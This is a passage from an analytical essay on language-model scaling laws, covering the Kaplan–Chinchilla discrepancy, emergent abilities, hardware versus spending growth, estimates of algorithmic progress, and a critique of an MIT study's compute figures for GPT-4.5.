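Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mostly for larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. By then, many laboratories had followed Kaplan's recommendation. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

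Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first copied Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time:

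| Set-up | Growth in best model size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 6.8 times |
| Counting the network's last layer | 5.1 times |
| Shorter warm-up | 4.0 times |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run | 3.7 times |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no lowering of the learning rate | 3.1 times |

The first correction is to count the computation in the layer that turns the network's result into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan left this layer out, although it accounts for most of the computation in very small models. Kaplan also began every run with a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose gradually, so small models needed extra text just to get through it. That made the need for text seem to grow slowly with compute. Adjusting the learning rate at the end of each run made little difference, and the final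 set-up reached the Chinchilla result without this adjustment.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also traced much of the disagreement to uncounted parameters in small models. They trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got either Kaplan's answer or Hoffmann's, depending only on whether they counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

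Here a bookkeeping choice and some poor settings in small experiments led several companies to divide very large budgets badly. Careful small experiments can still be useful. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that with thorough tuning, scaling laws appear even in models of a few million parameters, but warns that extrapolating from them requires care. The advice on balancing model size against data has also held up better than the original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the analysis in various ways and found the guidance robust.

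The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the finished model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and one recent model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 4,500.

### Two models with the same compute

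Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, the larger model trained on less text with the same compute. The results on several collections of tests were:

| Test | Gopher (280 billion parameters) | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |

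Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its average score also exceeded the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year later.

Two models with the same training compute and nearly the same design differed by 7.6 percentage points on MMLU, which is strong evidence against the claim that compute alone is enough to explain progress. By the corrected formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

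A supporter of the claim could answer that Chinchilla needed no new kind of network and that its developers only learned how to divide their compute between model size and training data. That answer works if "simple known methods" includes what was known in 2022, but not if it means the methods of 2020, because the best-known advice that year was wrong. The supporter could add, correctly, that laboratories might have made up for the poor split by roughly doubling their compute. But that applies only to this one mistake and leaves open whether compute was the largest contributor to progress overall.

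The comparison also has flaws. Chinchilla used an improved method of adjusting parameters, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mixture of the same text sources. Because it was trained on more text, its training data was also more likely to have included some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on pure prediction tests. They also had only these two comparable runs at this scale.

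### From lower loss to useful abilities

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. This difference of 0.026 accompanied large differences in exam results, although some of those may come from the other changes. Kaplan and colleagues had already suspected in 2020 that a small drop in loss towards the floor might bring a large improvement in quality. They compared loss to the total output of an economy, which can grow smoothly even though the total doesn't show which inventions made it grow.

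Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The paper lists 137 examples. In three-digit addition, for instance, models fail almost completely up to a certain size and then improve sharply, while their loss falls steadily throughout.

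In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model earns credit only if all ten are right. If its errors are independent, the scores are:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

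When a long answer counts as correct only if every token is right, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 70% seems to learn almost nothing, while an equal rise from 79% to 99% looks like a breakthrough. The jump disappears when each correct token earns partial credit.

This explains many cases, but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks in which scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit, including modular arithmetic and converting words into phonetic symbols. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found another mechanism by grouping questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones did the reverse. These trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed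 flat, then shot up once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict when this would happen, so a jump in the average can sometimes be predicted.

The scoring reply also matters less to users than to theorists. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure usefulness. A gradual improvement in the model can therefore cause a sudden change in what people can do with it.

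Some large gains in ability don't come from training compute. Bengio and colleagues mention that models became much better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step. Conversely, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was in line with the scaling laws. A developer can use the laws to predict roughly how far the loss will fall, but not which abilities will follow or whether customers will pay for them.

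### Where the extra compute came from

Training runs can grow because chips get cheaper or because developers spend more. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year over six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of 3.75 times a year, close to the fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs.

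Over ten years, cheaper computing multiplies training compute by about 58 (roughly 6 doublings), and greater investment multiplies it by about 9,500 (roughly 13 doublings). Bengio and colleagues report faster growth for the largest runs, about fivefold a year, which would make the share due to cheaper computing smaller still. The split is approximate because companies also use their hardware for research and for serving customers, and a developer can enlarge a run by training for longer.

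The cost of individual runs supports the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier run costs about 500 million dollars, 100 times the estimate for GPT-3 in 2020. If no developer had ever spent more than GPT-3's 5 million dollars on a run, the largest runs after six years of cheaper chips would use about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The actual largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. According to the Chinchilla formula, the extra money lowered the loss by about 0.05, as much as the first tenfold increase in the worked example.

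In 1976, Moravec wanted a million times more computing power. At a growth rate of 1.5 times a year, the computing that a fixed sum buys increases a millionfold in 34 years, so better technology alone could have closed this gap by 2010. Before 1990, AI laboratories used better technology to buy cheaper machines. In the last decade, companies have bought better chips and far more of them, and most of the growth in computing that made today's language models possible came from higher spending.

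That growth is harder to sustain than progress in chips. When runs grow fourfold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The price of computing falls by about half in that time, so the developer pays about five times as much for a run that removes another third of the loss above the floor. Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation of models to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each. If spending stopped growing, a tenfold increase would take almost six years because it would depend on cheaper chips alone.

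## How much of the gain comes from better algorithms

A developer who can't pay for ten times the compute may still reach a lower loss with a better method. Researchers' estimates of how fast methods have improved range from about 9% a year to a factor of 20 a year, depending on what they count.

### Lines that shift and lines that tilt

If an old method reaches a certain loss with an amount of compute *C*, and a new method reaches the same loss with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain at *C*. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT define the gain as a function because it may change with the amount of compute.

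When loss is plotted against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the old method's results form a line that slopes down to the right. Some improvements move the whole line to the left by the same distance. Equal distances on this axis represent equal factors, so a method that needs a quarter of the compute for a small model also needs a quarter for a huge one, and *f*(*C*) stays at 4.

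Other improvements make the line steeper, so the gain over the old method grows with compute. If the lines for the old and new methods cross, the new one is better on large models but worse on small ones, and a researcher who tests it only on small models will probably discard it. Improvements of this kind mostly help developers with large budgets, unlike those that shift the line, which help everyone equally.

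### The estimate from 231 published models

Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text, was known. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

*L* = *A*/(*N*·e^(*at*))^α + *B*/(*D*·e^(*bt*))^β

Here *t* is time in years, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which methods become more efficient in using parameters and data. The formula has no minimum loss term because the data were too noisy to estimate one. Since compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, effective compute grows at rate *a* + *b*, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (*a* + *b*) years. A combined rate of 0.99 gives a halving time of 0.7 years, or 8.4 months.

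That estimate came from the version they preferred after comparing about 90 by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Its 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the estimate to governments as an improvement of roughly two- to sixfold a year.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold from better methods, while training compute grew about a millionfold. That is about 14 doublings from methods and 20 from compute, so compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This method attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement to compute. For example, larger models and more text account for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and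 better methods account for 19%.

Compute is the largest contributor in both calculations, but it doesn't explain all of the progress in either. The figure of 22,000 is much less certain than the ranking. Ho and colleagues report that they never observed a gain that large, or even one of 10,000, between any two models in their data.

### What the published data leave out

The formula assumes that models from the same date differ in quality only because of their size and training text. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that part of a method's quality does not appear in the data, and that developers may choose how much compute to use based on that unobserved part.

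How laboratories choose the size of their training runs can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. If a laboratory with an unusually good method reaches its target with a small run and stops there, that run does as well as other laboratories' large ones, and compute looks less useful than it is. Matching one year's improvement by adding compute then seems to take a great deal of it, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. If laboratories instead use their best methods for their largest runs, gains from the methods are attributed to compute, and the estimate is too low.

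Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter. He accepts that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of his paper's estimate. The compute needed would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Published results can't settle the matter when the possible error is this large, so researchers need to train models with old and new methods side by side.

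### Taking a Transformer apart

In a small-scale experiment, Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
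| AdamW, which gives every parameter its own step size, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function for the neurons | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The gains from separate algorithmic improvements don't multiply as the usual theory assumes. Multiplying them, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, would make the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was a factor of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33.

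Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Anyone who tested the engine this way would overrate how much engines have improved. The measurements are also rough, since reading the gains from individual training runs instead of fitted lines changes one estimate from 1.33 to 2.7 and another from 7.9 to 5.9.

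Adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) brings the total gain to only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the statistical estimate of 22,000-fold. Either that estimate was far too high, or the gains are larger in large models.

### The Transformer against the LSTM

To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained whole families of models, with Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer, from which they had removed the four changes made since 2017. The fitted lines show how far a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss above the floor:

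| Design | Reduction for ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 19.3% |
| Retro Transformer | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 14.3% |

The two Transformers' scaling lines have almost the same slope, so the later changes mostly cut the compute needed by a similar factor at every loss. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer changed the slope, so the Transformer's advantage grew as the loss fell. At the loss of 5.3 used in the component tests, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much.

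The statistical study was unlikely to find this, because its formula let the Transformer's advantage change very little with scale. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at 6.6 for a budget of 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for 10²⁵ FLOP. Gundlach's lines give a gain of about 77 even at 2017 compute levels.

The gain from correcting Kaplan's advice on model size also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it by experiment. They assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's advice until the Chinchilla study, and used the Chinchilla formula to work out how much compute this wasted.

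They then extended all the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they take for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings (logarithms to base 2), or 88%. Most of "everything else" is a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, a figure taken from other studies.

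The factor of 3.7 was calculated with the original Chinchilla constants, which were wrong. The corrected constants give about 2.4. The 352 is the Transformer's full advantage divided by 3.7, so it would rise to about 550. The Transformer's share of the gain would grow, but the total wouldn't change, and the two changes together would still account for 88%.

By these figures, the scale-alone claim depends heavily on which year's methods count as the "simple known methods." Developers in 2023 using 2012 methods would have needed over 3,000 times as much compute to make up for the missing ideas. With 2017 methods, about ten times as much would have been enough (3.7 × 2.6), at least for pre-training loss. That is expensive, but the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in under two years, so by this measure the claim is close to true for the period after the Transformer.

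### How far the lines can be trusted

These conclusions depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used no more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions are about models trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more. The LSTM trend has to be extrapolated even further, because the fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what GPT-4 took, to match a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Nobody has trained an LSTM at anywhere near that scale.

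Small errors in the slopes lead to very large errors in the total gain over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25%. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the lines fixed at a point within the measured range, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they let the lines move there as well. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from October, quotes an earlier total of 6,930 from the same project, twice the current figure. The part that doesn't depend on scale was about 2.6 in that earlier estimate too.

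The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design, and found that removing dropout, a technique earlier LSTM researchers had recommended, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. More such discoveries could narrow the gap. But the true gap could also be wider, because the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens and Transformers may gain more from long passages.

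The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The Transformer's lead grew within the range tested, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar finding for models of speech sounds.

### Why the credit has no unique division

When a method's advantage grows with compute, there is no single correct answer to how much of the progress came from each. Suppose a laboratory has an old method and 100 units of compute, and some years later has a new method and 10,000 units. With 100 units, the new method does as well as the old one would with 400. With 10,000 units, it does as well as the old one would with 200,000. Effective compute, counted in units of the old method, is then:

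| | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 10,000 |
| New method | 400 | 200,000 |

Effective compute has grown 2,000-fold, but how much of that growth we attribute to the new method depends on whether we add it before or after the extra compute. If we add the compute first, it contributes a factor of 100 and the method a factor of 20. If we add the method first, it contributes a factor of only 4 and the compute a factor of 500.

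| Order of counting | Share of compute | Share of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 61% | 39% |
| Method first | 82% | 18% |
| Average of the two | 71% | 29% |

The method improves results by a factor of 4 at the old scale and 20 at the new one. The extra factor of 5 appears only when the laboratory has both the method and the compute, as with the old and new SAT solvers. The average in the last row comes from Shapley values, which treat the method and the compute equally. But this is a convention for sharing credit, and no experiment could show that 71% is the true figure.

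Questions about what would have happened otherwise do have definite answers. The extra compute alone would have brought a 100-fold gain, and the new method alone would have brought a fourfold gain.

In Gundlach's extrapolation for language models, all the algorithmic improvements reviewed together give about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a 3,360-fold gain at the compute levels of 2023. The first figure is smaller than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from growing compute, which made a few inventions more valuable.

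Even the growth rate depends on the standard of comparison. If a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year, their gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so by that standard there is no progress. The rate also depends on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to recognise images with 60% accuracy, roughly the level of AlexNet, halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

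*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a system's ability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of its methods and *T* its training compute. If both start at 1, doubling *A* alone changes nothing, doubling *T* alone doubles ability, and doubling both quadruples it. How much credit each factor gets for the quadrupling depends on which is counted first. If compute is counted first, ability doubles at each step, so each factor gets half the credit. If methods are counted first, compute gets all the credit, even though doubling it would only have doubled ability without the better methods.

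Compute may also make good methods easier to find. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that if the Transformer had remained undiscovered until 2026, even a badly built one would by then have beaten an LSTM so clearly that nobody could have missed it. Moravec had similarly hoped that more computing power would let researchers try rival methods and see which worked. Forethought also cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, to 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If these studies are right, more than 88% of the gain depended on scale.

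Compute and time rose together so closely in the data of Ho and colleagues that the fit could barely separate their effects. This weakens a defence of the older estimate that is correct in principle. The data include models of different sizes from the same year, and models with similar compute from different years, so the fit should have shown no algorithmic progress if later models did no better with the same compute.

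### Estimates for recent models

The studies so far measure loss after pre-training, and their data end in 2023. Newer estimates use test results, which also reflect some post-training. Because most tests are useful for only a few years, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each test a difficulty number, and when the two are equal, the model's predicted score on that test is 50%. This makes it possible to compare models that were not given the same tests. Albanie helped to develop this combined score.

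From such scores, researchers can estimate how much less compute a given capability takes each year. Ho's review for Epoch AI collects the results, including one estimate that deals specifically with catching up, meaning how quickly later models reach an existing level with less compute:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, scale-independent part | Pre-training loss | 1.09 | – |
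| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training loss | 2.1 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training loss | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Test results | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | Test results | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Catch-up estimate | Test results | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's review, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

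The range of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 study comes from a later calculation with updated data and is much wider than the study's original range. Whitfill and two colleagues used their own statistical model and estimated a threefold gain per year, with a range of 2 to 40.

The catch-up figure is the author's overall judgment, and the median of the measurements behind it was 16. For each level of capability, the author finds the models that reached it with progressively less compute and draws a line through them. Each line runs through so few models that the results can be absurd. At one level, compute requirements seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or over 200-million-fold, in a year.

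Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can use distillation. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach levels that somebody has already reached, but Ho notes that it doesn't let a developer reach higher ones. A catch-up rate of 20 therefore doesn't mean that better methods would improve the best models as much as twenty times the compute would.

Comparing two models directly gives a lower figure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions. In a review, Ho estimates the implied gain at two- to fivefold a year.

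His own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but he says this is a judgment that might change from day to day. He also finds it hard to reconcile with the history of model designs. Tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, yet the two have fairly similar designs. He suspects that scale-dependent improvements explain part of this discrepancy and that better training data explain more.

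### A sceptical count and the replies to it

The physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists the improvements by type and asks how much each could have contributed:

- **The core method**, meaning the network and how its parameters are adjusted. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he credits this with less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
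- **Longer passages.** New designs let models handle much longer texts without running out of memory. He thinks this matters a great deal but can't put a number on it.
- **Optimisation for particular chips.** This can save a lot of money, but it has a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.
- **Better data**, including distillation.
- **New kinds of training and use**, such as learning from human ratings and long reasoning. He doesn't think efficiency is a good measure of these.

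His tenfold estimate comes from roughly multiplying 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares companies' models and finds a similar gain of 7.5-fold from improvements shared across the industry, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

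Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that better methods now yield a gain of about fourfold a year. That would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but an outsider sees only more chips at the same 60%, so multiplying the company's gain by the growth in its compute counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, which Amodei has done for years.

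One reader of the essay objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may have been lower in earlier years. Another listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and claimed that one of them, Muon, a newer way of adjusting parameters, halves the compute by itself. One of the Gundlach paper's authors replied that it deliberately covers only the years up to 2023. Byrnes had already raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10 in response to such comments, so the count may well be too low.

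The same reader's figures support him on chips, though. Large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used 30 to 55% of their chips' capacity, with no clear upward trend.

The most important objection concerns post-training, the last item on Byrnes's list. If a small model with good post-training does as well as a much larger one without it, post-training has saved compute and has a compute-equivalent gain like any other method. Ho's review includes an estimate that this gain was roughly tenfold for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. That is as large as the entire gain Byrnes credits to the core method since 2018, but reasoning models use more compute every time someone runs them.

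## What separates the best models from the rest: compute or know-how

If better methods save as much compute as these estimates imply, a developer with good methods should be able to match one with far more chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026), Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT looked for evidence of this by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

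### One equation for 809 models

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and are adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Most of the models are open ones from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's compute with the 6*ND* rule. They then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates what each of several factors contributes when the others stay the same:

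log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The odds of a score are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 40% has odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, and log-odds of −0.41. Log-odds suit this purpose because, unlike percentages, they have no upper limit.

The period term is one number shared by all models released in the same nine to twelve months, and it represents methods that the whole field adopted. The developer term is one number for each major company, and it represents lasting advantages such as better data or better engineers. The remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

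Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This raises a score of 40% (log-odds of −0.41) to about 60% (log-odds of 0.38), a score of 10% to about 20%, and a score of 80% to about 90%.

The other terms can be converted into compute. The term for the last period is 0.69 higher than for the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of late 2024. The term for the middle period is 0.70, so all of this gain had arrived by mid-2024. Among major developers alone, the gain was only about 2.2-fold, and too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

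### Developers who get more from the same compute

Small developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as the most efficient companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, to reach the same score. At equal compute, an advantage that large would raise a score from 40% to 73%. This gap is the study's main evidence that some companies have a "secret sauce".

Models from the same company differed almost as much. After allowing for release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th percentile and models at the 10th. Two models from one developer with the same compute could score 70% and 40%. A company with a secret method that worked reliably would presumably get more even results. But some models are built for special purposes, such as writing code, and so do poorly on exam questions. Errors in the compute figures also make the gap look wider.

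Know-how matters most for small models. In early 2023, a major developer's model needed about 10^23.1 FLOP to score 15%. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. In the equation, shared methods and Nvidia's own advantage account for about equal shares of this reduction. However, Nvidia made the model by cutting down a larger one and then using distillation, so part of what looks like know-how is compute that Nvidia had already used on the larger model.

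The evidence is much weaker for the companies with the best models. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold, but the 95% interval runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. All three companies had few models in the data, and those models used far more compute than most others, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of a developer's know-how from the effect of its compute. The results therefore can't rule out that the leading companies have special know-how.

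### Two percentages that measure different things

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Period and developer together explain another 21%, and the equation leaves the remaining 47% unexplained. But for the best model in the data, the study puts compute's share at 77% in the first period and 88% in the last.

These figures don't conflict, because the 32% is a share of the differences between models and the 88% is a share of one model's score. Similarly, size might explain only a third of the differences in price between a city's flats, since location and condition vary so much, but most of the price of the most expensive flat could still be due to its enormous size.

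The 32% is also low because many leaderboard entries are versions of the same base model that different people have trained further. The 770 entries come from only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues usually assigned each version the compute of its base model, so compute can't explain any of the differences between those versions. Among major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%.

The paper's abstract confuses the two quantities by stating that compute explains 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier. The university's announcement, MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), gives the same range as the share of performance "explained by scale alone". Readers could easily conclude that know-how accounts for only 10 to 20% of the gap between a leading model and its rivals, but the study did not measure that share.

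The 77% and 88% also depend on where one chooses to start counting compute. Dividing up a single score requires this choice because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published shares are consistent with a count that starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it started at 10²¹ FLOP, the same coefficients would give 62% and 84%.

### The compute figure for GPT-4.5

Comparing the best models of the first and last periods avoids this problem, because the starting point cancels out. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% in the last, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, which is more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts from its compute.

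This result assumes that GPT-4.5 took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, so the 6*ND* rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which matches the 10^27.6 used in the paper's appendix.

OpenAI has not published a figure, but outside estimates are far lower. Andrej Karpathy, who tried GPT-4.5 before its release, put its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's (quoted in Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶, but its figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok-3, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, and in July 2026 the largest that Epoch AI knew of was still only about 5 × 10²⁶.

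The hardware points the same way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so even the largest number of chips running for the longest time without any waste would give

100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

about a third of the paper's figure. Less precise arithmetic could double the speed, which still would not be enough. At the 30 to 50% of top speed that large runs usually achieve, the range is roughly 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶.

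The likely cause is that the study counts all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models instead of only the active ones. The same error is clear for another model in the paper, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the active parameters. The paper uses 10^25.8, which is the result for all 671 billion and is about 18 times too high. This overcount may also be why DeepSeek comes out as the least efficient of the major developers.

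For GPT-4.5, the paper relies on size estimates from the website LifeArchitect, which are very loose. The site's page *GPT 5*, for instance, gives a range of 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters for that model. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* contains a guess that GPT-4.5 has 5 to 7 trillion parameters, of which only about 600 billion are active. If that is right, counting all the parameters would inflate the estimate of the model's compute about tenfold.

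### What a smaller figure changes

Smaller compute figures can be put into the same equation, with its coefficients unchanged. The gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, in log-odds, then divides as follows, apart from rounding:

| | Paper's figure, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Ten times GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
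| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total gain | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
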